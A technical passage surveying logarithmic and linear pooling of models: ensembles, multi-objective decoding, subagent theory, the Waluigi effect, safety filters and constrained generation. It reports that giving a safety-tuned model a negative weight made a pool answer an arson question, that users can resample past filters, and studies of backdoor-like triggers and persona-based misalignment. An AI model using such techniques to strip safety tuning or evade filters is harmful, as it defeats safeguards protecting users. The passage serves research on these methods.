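The fitted pool generally beat best-of-N selection using either one model's score or the plain sum of all four. Always choosing the candidate with the highest pooled score worked better still. When Phi, the strongest model, generated the answers, every method improved only slightly on Phi alone.

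Phi has the largest weight in every row, as its accuracy suggests. The other weights are harder to interpret. Because the scores are averages, a weight of 33.9 is equivalent to a power of only 0.17 on the full probability of a 200-token answer. Gemma, which generates the candidates, also has influence that its fitted weight does not show. If the correction for generating the candidates uses average scores too, as the description implies, Gemma's weight of −0.038 corresponds to a power of about 0.995 on its full probability.

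A negative weight doesn't prove that a model favors wrong answers either. Gemma's weight is −9.44 when Qwen2 generates the answers but 4.65 when Phi does. If two models both favor some irrelevant feature, such as a familiar style, a negative weight on one can cancel the other's preference for it. Wang and colleagues note on a poster about the work that the correlation between members' errors plays a key role.

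The paper describes these experiments as a proof of concept. The method depends on trusted labels, which are easy to get for school mathematics but much harder to get for qualities such as honesty or harmlessness. Fitting four weights requires far fewer labels than training a model, but the weights suit only the kinds of prompts and candidates used to fit them.

### Changing a trade-off without retraining

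When the right balance between objectives varies from user to user, no single fitted set of weights is enough. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* offers an earlier approach. In it, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) tune a separate model for each reward, starting from the same base model with the same β, and then pool the tuned models. For two rewards,

π₁(x)^w₁ · π₂(x)^w₂ ∝ π0(x)^(w₁+w₂) · exp((w₁·r₁(x) + w₂·r₂(x))/β)

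If the weights sum to 1, the base model has its usual weight of 1, and the pool is the exact optimum for the weighted sum of rewards. A user can therefore change the trade-off between the rewards by changing w₁ and w₂, without calling the reward models. Realignment is the special case in which one of the models is the untuned base.

The procedure, multi-objective decoding, applies the formula one token at a time, so it has the usual errors of stepwise pooling. Because it always picks the highest-scoring token, it returns a single text instead of a random sample.

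Shi and colleagues tuned LLaMA2-7B separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. At equal weights, multi-objective decoding achieved 12.8 percent more overall reward than averaging the three models' parameters. When trading off harmlessness against humor, it did worse than retraining a model for each weighting, but retraining takes much more compute.

Negative weights also worked. The researchers tuned one model on general preferences and another on safety, then gave them weights of 5 and −4. The harmlessness score fell from −8.26 for the first model alone to −14.88 for the pool, which enthusiastically answered a question about setting fire to a house. Anyone who has both models can therefore use the safety-tuned one to make the other less safe, without training a harmful model.

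They also combined three models of the Tülu family, which specialize in coding, safety and general quality.

| Model or weights (coding, safety, general) | Coding | Mathematics | Reasoning | Toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety model | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| General model | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |
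| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.58 |

Shi and colleagues report improvements of 7.9 to 33.3 percent for the last combination, but only relative to the coding model. In mathematics, the combination did worse than either of the other two models. With nearly equal weights, the pool scored higher than every member on reasoning but lower than every member on coding. The identity does not strictly apply here, because the coding model was smaller than the others and was trained only on example answers, without a KL-penalized reward.

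Multi-objective decoding requires one tuned model per reward. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, instead train one model that can write outputs to match a description of their properties. To use a new reward function, they sample a set of descriptions, calculate the reward of each, and standardize these rewards to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. At each token, they compute

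log π(token) + γ · average of [standardized reward · (log π(token | description) − log π(token))]

This is a pool of one unconditional model and many conditional ones. Descriptions with above-average rewards get positive weights and the rest get negative ones. The standardized rewards sum to zero, so the unconditional model keeps a weight of exactly 1. For example, with two descriptions and γ = 2, the pool multiplies the unconditional probability of each token by its probability under the better description and divides by its probability under the worse one. Dividing can inflate the probabilities of rare tokens, so the method allows only tokens from the most likely 95 percent of the unconditional distribution.

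Peysakhovich and Berman trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to write drug-like molecules as strings of characters. They tested 24 reward functions, such as keeping molecular weight near a target while limiting some other property. A score of 0 corresponds to the unguided model, and a score of 1 to the best combination of properties they could identify by inspection. With guidance, the median score across reward functions was 0.17 using two descriptions, 0.39 using eight and 0.56 using 64. Reinforcement learning, which had to start afresh for each reward function, had a median of 0.51 after 1,000 steps and 0.59 after 2,000. Guidance did not make the molecules less varied.

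Asking directly for the best combination of properties did better still, with a median of 0.78. But this requires knowing the combination in advance, and it can fail if the training data contain few examples of it. For one reward that traded drug-likeness against fat solubility, the direct request scored −0.14, while guidance with 64 descriptions scored 0.59. Guidance is slow, though, because the model must process each token once for every description. To reduce this computation, Peysakhovich and Berman briefly trained the model to imitate the guided version, which sped up later reinforcement learning. Longer imitation eventually made training diverge.

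### When one weight per model is too coarse

In all these methods, a model's weight applies to the whole output. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models*, argue that this is the wrong target when each model has learned only part of the output. They studied puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids of colored cells and applies it to a new grid. One of their models learned which cells are background, and another was trained only on the colors of the remaining cells.

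Suppose a cell should be background. The first model gives background, red and blue probabilities of 0.97, 0.015 and 0.015. The color model, which was never trained to predict background, gives 0.001, 0.6 and 0.399. With weights of one each, the pool makes red the most likely choice at 56 percent and background the least likely at 6 percent, because the color model gives background almost no probability. Lowering the color model's weight would correct this cell but reduce its influence in the colored cells, where only its predictions are useful.

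Huang and colleagues' method, FactorDiff, chooses the model with the largest gap between its two highest probabilities for each cell at every step of generation. In this example, that is the background model. The chosen model has a pooling weight of 1 in that cell, and the others have a weight of 0.

Alone, the color and background models solved 3.3 and 0.2 percent of the grids. Multiplying their predictions with equal weights solved 73.2 percent. The best method with a single weight per model, which used the same kind of correction that Skreta and colleagues applied to guidance, solved 78.4 percent, and FactorDiff solved 90.5 percent. A model trained on the full task solved 93.0 percent alone. Combining it with the background model lowered this to 91.0 percent with the equal-weight product and raised it to 94.0 percent with FactorDiff. When both models were trained on the full task, FactorDiff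 and the best single-weight method tied at 95.2 percent.

Choosing cell by cell may matter less when the models overlap. In a separate test with two full-task models, FactorDiff solved 94.8 percent of 24,000 grids, while the better model alone solved 89.5 percent. Neither model could solve 132 of the grids that FactorDiff got right, so most of the gain came from grids that one of them could. The method assumes that a confident model is usually right. All the test grids came from the same 120 tasks used in training, so the results do not show whether that assumption holds on unfamiliar tasks.

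Fixed weights can also fail when a person's preferences vary between prompts. In *EXACT*, Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) found that one person preferred numbered steps for a lasagna recipe but flowing prose for advice on last-minute studying. A fixed weight on a reward for structured answers would suit only one of these requests. Their method finds the person's most similar earlier prompt and adds the preferences inferred from it to the new prompt.

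## Whether each member of a pool gains

The weights in the previous section were fitted to maximize an outside score, such as accuracy on labeled questions. One can also judge a pool by its members' own standards. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) treats a neural network as a logarithmic pool of "subagents", each a probability distribution over the same outcomes. A language model's last layer applies a softmax to the logits, so any way of splitting the logits into a sum makes the output distribution a normalized product of distributions, which is a logarithmic pool.

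They take log pᵢ(x) as the value of outcome x to member i. A member's gain from joining the pool is then

gain of i = (average of log pᵢ under the pool) − (average of log pᵢ under pᵢ)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Lee and colleagues show that the gain also equals

H(pᵢ) − H(pool) − KL(pool‖pᵢ)

where H is entropy. Because KL divergence is never negative, a member can gain only if the pool is less spread out than the member itself.

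### Two outcomes, three outcomes and linear pools

If there are only two outcomes, and the weights are positive and sum to one, two members with different beliefs cannot both gain. Let xᵢ be the probability that member i gives the first outcome, and x the pool's probability. The gain simplifies to

(x − xᵢ) · log(xᵢ/(1−xᵢ))

Suppose two members with equal weights assign probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 to one of two outcomes. Their odds are 4 and 1.5, the geometric mean of the odds is 2.449, and the pool's probability is 0.710. The first member loses about 0.125 nats and the second gains about 0.045. The pool's probability always lies strictly between the members' probabilities, so when both favor the same outcome, the more confident one loses. If they favor different outcomes, both lose. By the same argument, in a pool of more than two members, at least one of the members with the highest and lowest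 probabilities always loses.

The theorem depends on the weights summing to one. If each member instead has a weight of one, the odds multiply to 6, the pool's probability is 0.857, and both members gain, by 0.079 and 0.104 nats. The weights in tilted distributions always sum to more than one, so the impossibility does not carry over to them.

With three or more outcomes, all members can gain even when the weights sum to one. In Lee and colleagues' construction, each member puts nearly all its probability on a shared outcome, a small amount on a private outcome, and almost none on the other members' private outcomes. For example, two members could have the distributions (0.899, 0.1, 0.001) and (0.899, 0.001, 0.1). At equal weights the pool is about (0.978, 0.011, 0.011), and each member gains about 0.129 nats. Each member's very low probability on the other's private outcome pulls down that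 outcome's probability in the pool, which leaves more for the shared outcome.

A third outcome makes this possible but does not guarantee it. The earlier pair (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) also agree on one outcome, yet each member loses 0.28 nats at equal weights. Lee and colleagues prove that for some sets of members, such as those sharply peaked on different outcomes, no positive weights let every member gain. Apart from some special cases, a pool also cannot be split into almost identical members that all gain.

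Under a linear pool, the members cannot all gain. Unless the members are identical, the entropy of the mixture is higher than the weighted average of their entropies, so the weighted average of their gains is negative and at least one member loses. In the example where both members gained 0.129 nats from the logarithmic pool, both lose 0.228 nats from the linear one.

### Is log probability a fair measure of welfare?

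By this measure, a member does best when the pool puts all its probability on that member's most likely outcome. In the earlier example of two identical members, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with weights of one each, both gain 0.21 nats from the sharpening alone, although neither contributes anything the other lacked. If the pool always produced the first outcome, both would gain 0.39 nats, so mode collapse would count as an improvement for them. A member that gives every outcome the same probability never gains or loses, whatever the pool.

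Lee and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that language models are trained to maximize log probability. But training fits a model to fixed text, so the best model matches the distribution of the text. The gain instead scores varying outcomes under a fixed member, so the best pool always produces the same outcome. The defense is stronger if a distribution represents preferences. Lee and colleagues borrow this reading from active inference, a theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it tries to bring about. An agent that mostly wants food may well be happiest if it always gets food. The defense is weak if the distribution represents uncertainty or a deliberate variety of good answers.

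An alternative measure of welfare is −KL(pool‖pᵢ), which is highest when the pool equals the member's own distribution, so no member could gain from any pool. The logarithmic pool maximizes the weighted average of this measure. The unanimity theorems are correct, but every gain in them comes from the pool's lower entropy.

### Are the members found or imposed?

Another theorem makes it hard to treat a decomposition as a discovery about a network. Any distribution without zeros is the logarithmic pool of any chosen number of distinct members, at any weights that sum to one, provided at least two weights are positive. To split (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into two members with equal weights, we can choose the first freely, for instance (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), which ranks the outcomes in the opposite order. Squaring the original probabilities, dividing by the chosen ones and rescaling gives the other member, about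 (0.919, 0.077, 0.004). The same method can produce an opposed subagent for any model that assigns no outcome zero probability.

Both members lose in this example, so requiring every member to gain would rule it out. If all members gain in one decomposition, many others also meet this requirement, because small opposite changes to two members leave the pool unchanged and the gains positive. Larger changes can turn a member's gain into a loss. Lee and colleagues show that a member that gains can always be split into two parts, one of which loses, without changing the pool, so whether every member gains depends on how finely one divides the network.

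In *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, Ren, Lee and Kondor avoid some of this freedom by using components that the network's architecture already defines. They divided the components of three open language models into groups and called a division feasible if no group had a negative gain. Random divisions were often feasible in Llama 3.1 8B, rarely in Pythia 1.4B and never in Gemma 2 2B. A genetic algorithm, which searches by repeatedly altering and selecting candidates, found a feasible division in all but one of the cases tested. When they scrambled the models' parameters while preserving the spread of values in each block, both random division and the search produced far fewer feasible divisions.

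The scrambled controls are good evidence that training produces something the gain can detect. They do not show that it is a set of subagents, and Ren and colleagues leave that open. The gains also depend on how each component is scaled, which is a matter of convention. Contributions that add up in the logits each have a weight of one, but the theorems need weights that sum to one, so converting between the two requires choosing a scale for each component.

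### Does strengthening one persona strengthen its opposite?

The *Waluigi effect* is named after the malicious counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. *Waluigi Effect*, a wiki entry from 2023, defines it as how easily a prompt can switch a language model from one personality to its opposite. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* explains this informally: a trait such as kindness is hard to define, but once a model has the concept, its opposite is easy to find.

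Lee and colleagues propose a mechanism based on pooling. They keep the members fixed and change only their weights. Each member has a log profile,

vᵢ(x) = log pᵢ(x) − (average of log pᵢ under the pool)

and two members are opposed if their profiles have a negative covariance under the pool. For small changes Δw in the weights,

change in log pool(x) ≈ Δw₁·v₁(x) + … + Δwₖ·vₖ(x)

Suppose the weight of a benevolent member, Luigi, rises by δ, while the pool's log-probabilities change by no more than ε in root mean square. Let s be the standard deviation of Luigi's profile. The covariance between the pool's change and Luigi's profile is then at most ε·s, and Luigi's own contribution to it is δ·s². If δ·s exceeds ε, the other members' contributions must cancel part of Luigi's, so either an opposed member gains weight or a member aligned with Luigi loses some.

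The theorem's main case has a single opposed member, Waluigi, and assumes that no aligned member loses weight. The theorem concludes that Waluigi's weight must rise. But the weight changes must sum to zero, so if Luigi gains weight and no aligned member loses any, Waluigi must lose weight. Whenever δ·s exceeds ε by more than the approximation error, the assumptions contradict each other, so no update can satisfy them all.

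The conclusion can still hold if a neutral member, whose profile is uncorrelated with Luigi's, gives up weight. The paper's definition counts such members as aligned. Suppose Luigi gives a helpful reply probability 0.9, Waluigi gives it 0.1 and a neutral member gives it 0.5, with weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The pool then gives it probability 0.71. If Luigi's weight rises to 0.6 and the pool stays the same, Waluigi's weight must rise to 0.2 and the neutral member's fall to 0.2.

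Even in this version, the opposed persona grows only because the pool is required to stay the same. If Waluigi's weight stayed at 0.1 and the neutral member's fell to 0.3, the model would be helpful 75 percent of the time, which is presumably why someone would strengthen Luigi. Lee and colleagues justify this requirement partly by the need to keep a pool in which every member gains, but ordinary training does not reward keeping such a pool. A KL penalty limits how far the pool moves, but it allows any change that earns enough reward. The theorem also does not show that hostile replies become easier to elicit, because a pool with the same probabilities behaves the same way whatever weights we assign to its members. Predicting a change under new prompts would require knowing how prompts alter the weights.

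### Eliciting the opposed persona and then suppressing it

The second persona theorem supports deliberately bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it. Let A be a set of harmful outcomes. For a small update, the change in the probability of A is approximately the covariance between the change in log-probability and an indicator that equals 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. If updates can only combine the existing members' profiles, the largest reduction is ε times the standard deviation of the part of the indicator that those profiles can reproduce. Adding a new profile allows a larger reduction if it is correlated with the part they cannot reproduce. The proof applies Pythagoras's theorem with covariance in place of the dot product.

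Suppose harmful outcomes have a probability of 10 percent, so the indicator's standard deviation is 0.3. Let ε be 0.1, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.005. If the best combination of existing profiles has a correlation of 0.6 with the indicator, the update can lower the probability of harm by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 1.8 percentage points. If Waluigi adds an independent direction with a correlation of 0.5, the combined correlation is √(0.36 + 0.25), or about 0.78, and the possible reduction is 2.3 points.

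This calculation does not require the new direction to be malevolent. The correlation is squared, so a new benevolent persona with a correlation of −0.5 would help equally. The theorem compares a larger set of possible updates with a smaller one, labeled "pure" reinforcement.

It also assumes that the new direction can be added without making harmful outcomes more common or using any of the KL budget. Training a model to display Waluigi would normally do both. In the example, the benefit is about half a percentage point, so the strategy fails if eliciting Waluigi makes the model worse by more than that before suppression begins.

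Eliciting Waluigi does not benefit a model that can already represent its training target. KL-penalized training with a reward of 1 for avoiding A changes the log-probabilities in exact proportion to the indicator, apart from a constant. The correlation is therefore already perfect, and the model gets the full 3-point reduction without a new persona. Eliciting Waluigi can help only if the network or the training method could not otherwise separate harmful outcomes from harmless ones.

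The first-order approximation also fails at ordinary training strengths. With β = 0.5 and the same reward, it predicts that harm will fall from 10 percent to −8 percent, while the exact tilted distribution gives 1.5 percent.

### Evidence from trained models

Lee and colleagues report no experiments on personas and describe their analysis as a theoretical baseline that does not identify personas inside any particular model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of Lee and colleagues' recommendation in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of toxic text from the forum 4chan. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering, which shifts the model's internal activations as it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two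 sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP).

| Treatment | Toxigen, clean data | Toxigen, 10% toxic data | RTP, clean data | RTP, 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
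| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model with toxic data started out worse and ended up better under every treatment, although supervised fine-tuning made little difference. The result for direct preference optimization is the most relevant to pooling, because it trains on pairs of better and worse replies and its target is a tilted distribution. The method's benefit shrank when the share of toxic data rose to 20 percent.

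Li and colleagues also found that linear classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activations of a model trained with toxic data than from those of a model trained without it. This resembles the new direction in the theorem. Unlike the theorem, the experiment accounted for the disadvantage of starting with a more toxic model. But it did not compare the treatments at equal KL divergence, and strong steering damaged the toxic-data model's predictions of ordinary text more than the clean model's. Adding data before a model has learned the concept also differs from eliciting a persona that it already has.

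Inoculation prompting is closer to eliciting a persona. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of an unwanted trait while a prompt asks for that trait, then remove the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests instructions to misbehave and finds that prompts that elicit the trait more strongly before training leave less of it afterward. But in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), such prompts often failed to elicit harmful behavior, possibly because the models refused.

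A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models to write insecure code under a prompt calling them malicious and evil. The models showed no broader misalignment under default prompts, but they did when told "You are evil", and to some degree even when told that they write insecure code. Inoculation thus seems to tie the trait to certain prompts without removing it.

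In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a model trained on a fictional character's benevolent goals adopted the opposite goals in another context. The character is malevolent in an earlier film, so the model could have learned both versions from its pretraining text. The result shows that a model trained on good behavior can still adopt an opposed persona, but it is not evidence that the persona's weight rose to compensate.

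## Composing safety filters and other constraints

Developers often place several filters between a model and its users. One might check for instructions for making weapons, and another for private data. If the system discards each blocked output and draws again until one passes, users receive samples from the filtered model. A filter is a member of the pool that assigns 1 to every passing output and 0 to every other output, so at any positive weight it gives failing outputs zero probability.

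### Several filters

Multiplying the base model by several filters leaves only the outputs that pass all of them. Running the filters in a different order changes the amount of computation but not the resulting distribution, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Applying the same filter twice has the same effect as applying it once, whereas including the same reward twice doubles its weight.

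This is true only of deterministic filters. A language model that judges outputs may pass an output on one run and block it on the next. If the judge passes output x with probability a(x), resampling multiplies π0(x) by a(x), and a second independent run does so again. If each harmful reply passes 10 percent of the time and each harmless one 95 percent of the time, every run divides the odds of a harmful reply by 9.5.

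How much two filters change the model depends on how often the same output fails both. Suppose 10 percent of the base model's outputs fail one filter and 20 percent fail the other. The joint pass rate A is then 70 percent plus the share of outputs that fail both, and the KL divergence of the filtered model from the base model is −log A.

| Overlap of the failures | Fail both | Pass both (A) | KL cost in nats | Increase in passing outputs (1/A) |
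|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested (every failure of the first also fails the second) | 10% | 80% | 0.22 | 1.25 times |
| Independent | 2% | 72% | 0.33 | 1.39 times |
| Disjoint (no output fails both) | 0% | 70% | 0.36 | 1.43 times |

Applied separately, the filters produce KL divergences of 0.11 and 0.22 nats from the unfiltered distribution. The combined divergence equals their sum exactly when the failures are independent. If the failures are nested, the first filter adds no divergence beyond the second's, and if they are disjoint, the total exceeds the sum. The range is much wider with more filters. Ten filters that each block 10 percent of outputs would together pass 90 percent if the failures are nested, 35 percent if they are independent, and none if they are disjoint.

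### Harms that the filters miss

Resampling makes every passing output more common by the same factor, 1/A, including harmful outputs that the filters miss. If a harm that neither filter detects appears once in 1,000 base-model replies, it appears 1.39 times in 1,000 after independent filtering. A filter for an unrelated fault, such as rudeness, can therefore make an undetected harm more frequent.

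The increase is small when most outputs pass, but A varies between prompts and is lowest on those that most often draw harmful replies. If 95 percent of the base model's replies to a prompt are harmful, and a filter catches 98 percent of those and never blocks a harmless reply, only 6.9 percent of all replies pass. These are the 5 percent that are harmless and the 1.9 percent that are harmful but missed by the filter. After resampling, 28 percent of the replies that users see are harmful.

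Many systems show a fixed refusal instead of drawing again. The user then receives

A · (filtered model) + (1−A) · (the refusal)

which is a linear pool. It is not a logarithmic pool of the base model and the filter, because such a pool would preserve the base model's odds between all passing texts, including the refusal. Every other passing output keeps its old probability. On the prompt above, users would see a refusal 93.1 percent of the time and a harmful reply 1.9 percent of the time.

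KL divergence is a poor guide to which system is safer. With a pass rate of 72 percent, both systems move 28 percent of the probability away from blocked outputs. Resampling spreads it over everything that passes, for a divergence of 0.33 nats from the base model. Replacement puts it all on one text, and if the base model writes that exact text once in a million replies, the divergence is 3.5 nats. Yet replacement leaves the harmful outputs that the filter misses at their old frequency, while resampling makes them more frequent.

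This advantage depends on users accepting the refusal. A user who keeps asking until the system stops refusing is sampling from the filtered model. Systems that make a limited number of attempts before refusing fall in between. With up to five attempts, the same prompt produces a harmful reply 8.3 percent of the time.

### Constraints on averages

Some requirements concern the whole distribution rather than each output. A developer might want the average harm score to stay below a threshold, or half of all generated biographies to be about women. No filter on single outputs can express the second requirement, since each biography is acceptable on its own.

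Let c(x) be a harm score and t the highest average allowed. The developer wants the largest penalized reward J(π) among models whose average of c is at most t. A Lagrange multiplier μ, which is a nonnegative price on harm, turns this into maximizing

J(π) − μ·(average of c under π − t)

For a fixed μ, this is the usual objective with reward r − μ·c, apart from a constant. Its optimum is

π(x) ∝ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) · exp(−μ·c(x)/β)

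The constraint adds another member to the pool, exp(−c), with weight μ/β. If the average harm score is already at most t when μ is zero, μ stays at zero. Otherwise, μ must rise until the average equals t. At that point μ·(average of c − t) is zero, so the pooled model's penalized objective, J − μ·(average of c − t), equals its J. Any other model that meets the constraint has a penalized objective at least as large as its own J, but no larger than the pooled model's, which is the maximum. No such model can therefore have a higher J than the pooled model.

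For instance, the base probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with rewards 0, 1 and 2 gave a tilted distribution of (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) at β = 1. Suppose the third text has a harm score of 1 and the others have a score of 0, so that the average harm is 0.34. A threshold of 0.4 is already met, so its weight is zero. A threshold of 0.1 requires a weight of 1.55 and gives (0.38, 0.52, 0.10), with the odds between the first two texts unchanged. A threshold of 0 requires the third text to have zero probability, which happens only in the limit of infinite weight, where the constraint becomes a filter. A threshold below 0 cannot be met.

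Each constraint has its own multiplier, and whether a constraint has room to spare depends on the others. If one constraint limits a harm score to 0.1 and another limits the same score to 0.2, the looser one gets a multiplier of zero. Constraints avoid the double counting that occurs when developers add overlapping rewards. But if constraints are incompatible, no multipliers can satisfy them all. A model can't refuse at least 60 percent of the time and answer fully at least 60 percent of the time if no reply does both. An algorithm that keeps raising the multiplier of whichever constraint is violated would raise both forever.

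A limit on average harm also allows individual replies that a filter would block. An average harm score of 0.01 could mean that every reply is slightly harmful or that one in 100 is as harmful as possible.

### Tests on text

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, put filters and average constraints in one framework. They seek the distribution closest to the base model among those that meet every requirement exactly. If any distribution meets them all, the solution is unique. It is the base model multiplied by an indicator for the outputs that the requirements leave possible and by an exponential factor for each average. The weights in these factors can be positive or negative because the averages must equal their targets, not just stay on one side of them.

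Khalifa and colleagues first estimate the weights from base-model samples, then train a network π toward the resulting target p by reducing KL(p‖π). They tested this method on GPT-2 with 17 filters, such as requiring a particular word or a very positive tone. It kept outputs more varied than the reward-based methods did. When they required very positive text, a standard method with a KL penalty produced one sentence 4,418 times in 10,000 samples and another 3,560 times. Their method still produced some outputs that failed the filters when training stopped after 30,000 steps.

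They also used a version of GPT-2 that writes short biographies, only 7.4 percent of which were about women. The exact target for a 50 percent share multiplies the probability of every biography of a woman by 6.8 and of every other biography by 0.54. This preserves the relative probabilities within each group, so the overall share of any trait that is more common in one group also changes. If 30 percent of the women and 10 percent of the others were artists, for example, the overall share of artists would rise from 11.5 to 20 percent, even though the constraint doesn't mention artists.

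The trained model reached about 36 percent women. Part of the shortfall may come from the estimated target, because Khalifa and colleagues stopped fitting the weights once the squared error fell below 0.01. With a single constraint, this allows an error of 10 percentage points, so the target may have contained only 40 percent women.

In another test, they asked for 40 percent biographies of scientists, 40 percent of artists, and 10 percent each of people in business and sports. Science rose from 1.5 to about 20 percent and art from about 10 to 32 percent, while business and sports ended at 10 and 12 percent. The targets add up to 100 percent, so if the categories don't overlap, meeting them would mean eliminating every other kind of biography, and those made up more than half of the original output. Finite weights can only approach that limit, which made the request much harder to meet than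 it looks from each target alone.

In the final experiment, all biographies had to be about one profession and half had to be about women. Across four professions, 75 to 93 percent of outputs met the first requirement, and 29 to 38 percent were about women. A distribution that meets both requirements exists, but the trained models fell well short of it, especially for science, the rarest profession in the base model's outputs.

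### Finding the weights before training

For constraints with thresholds, the obvious procedure is to train a model, measure its violations, adjust the multipliers and train again. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid the repeated training. With one harm constraint, their method finds the μ ≥ 0 that minimizes

D(μ) = average over prompts of β·log(average under π0 of exp((r(x) − μ·(c(x) − t))/β))

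This function gives the highest value of the Lagrangian for a given μ. It is never below the constrained optimum and equals it at the optimal multiplier, assuming that some model strictly satisfies the constraint. The function is convex and involves only averages under the base model. Developers can therefore sample replies once, score them, calculate the multipliers and then train once on the adjusted reward. They can reuse the scored replies to try other thresholds.

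Huang and colleagues tested the first stage on 128 replies that Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, generated for each of 1,000 prompts. They scored the replies with an existing safety model, and the multiplier converged quickly for several thresholds. They also prove that the multipliers are unique if no weighted combination of the safety scores is constant across replies to the same prompt. If two constraints have the same score and threshold, and meeting them requires a positive weight, the solution determines only the sum of their multipliers.

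The method is only as accurate as the base-model samples. When β is small, rare replies with high adjusted rewards dominate the average in D, and 128 replies may include none of them. The calculation also assumes that training reaches the tilted distribution, so a model that doesn't reach it can violate a constraint even if the multiplier is exact. Because the constraint averages over prompts as well as replies, a model can satisfy it while doing very badly on a few prompts.

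### Constraints on distance from other models

A developer can also require a model to stay within a set KL divergence of several others. If the constraints are on KL(π‖πᵢ), the model that satisfies them while staying closest to π0 is a logarithmic pool, with weights proportional to 1 for π0 and to the Lagrange multiplier μᵢ for each πᵢ. Such constraints can easily conflict. For the distributions (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), the average of the two divergences is at least about 0.166 nats, so no model can be within 0.1 nats of both.

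*Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training* (Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro, 2024) uses the reverse divergence, KL(πᵢ‖π), in its constraints and the same direction in its objective. The optimum is a linear pool with weights again proportional to 1 and μᵢ. It can guarantee a minimum presence for a group of images, but it cannot veto anything. If the groups don't overlap, the paper's formula for the weights simplifies to exp(−bᵢ), where bᵢ is the largest divergence allowed from group i. For example, a limit of 1.61 nats reserves 20 percent of the output for that group. Limits that reserve more than 100 percent in total are incompatible.

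Khalafi and colleagues alternate between training the diffusion model and updating the multipliers. In their tests, constrained models generated more images from underrepresented classes than unconstrained ones. When they adapted a pretrained model to new data, the constraints also reduced overfitting and helped the model keep its original abilities.

### Learning the chance of passing

Resampling takes a lot of compute when few outputs pass the filter. A diffusion sampler could avoid this by steering toward samples that pass from the start, but a test such as "does this molecule contain a ring?" works only on finished samples, and its yes-or-no result provides no gradient.

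Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, train a small network to estimate h, the probability that a partly denoised sample will pass once finished. To train it, they test clean samples, add noise to them, and have the network predict each test result from the noisy version. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average result, which is the pass probability. The diffusion model itself doesn't change. At each step, the sampler uses

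filtered score = base score + gradient of log h

If the scores and h are exact and the steps are small, this gives the filtered model, apart from a small error in the starting noise. The function h supplies the information about later steps that ordinary stepwise pooling loses.

The gradient's size matters as well as its direction. The gradient of log h is the gradient of h divided by h, so for the same gradient of h, a sample that is less likely to pass gets a stronger push. Some guidance methods rescale every push to the same length. Jaiswal and Farooque compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, keeping the average push at each noise level unchanged. With equal pushes, pass rates on two tests fell from 98–100 percent to 80–83 percent.

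Guidance saves the most time when passing is rare. On one test that the base model passed 1.7 percent of the time, rejection sampling needed about 59 draws per passing image. Guided samples passed at rates of 95.5 to 99.0 percent and took about 1/54 as much time per passing image as rejection sampling. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much larger model, guidance toward grayscale images raised the pass rate from 7.2 percent to only 60.0 percent, even at γ = 75.

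In these experiments, γ multiplies the gradient of log h and is greater than 1. This should not change the target on finished images, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to the power γ. But on QM9, a dataset of small molecules, raising γ from 2 to 50 increased one filter's pass rate from 88.7 to 99.5 percent and reduced the share of distinct molecules from 92.4 to 63.2 percent. The filtered model is the same at both settings, so the sampler caused this loss of variety.

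### Adding the gradients for two tests

If a sample must pass two tests, a natural shortcut is to train a network for each and add the gradients of log h₁ and log h₂. This treats h₁·h₂ as the probability of passing both. The sum is exact if, at every noise level, the two results are independent given the partly denoised sample.

Without this independence, the sum can point the wrong way. For example, suppose one noisy image has a 50 percent chance of passing each test, and the finished versions that pass one also pass the other, so its chance of passing both is 50 percent. A second noisy image has a 60 percent chance of passing each test but only a 20 percent chance of passing both. Multiplying the separate chances gives 0.25 for the first image and 0.36 for the second, so the summed gradients favor the second, although the first is more likely to pass both tests.

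Independence across all finished images is a different condition. Near the end of denoising, a sample almost determines both results, so the product is nearly correct even for strongly related tests. At very high noise, the sample carries almost no information about the results, so the product may be wrong, but by nearly the same factor everywhere, and the gradients are close to zero. Most of the error should therefore arise at intermediate noise levels.

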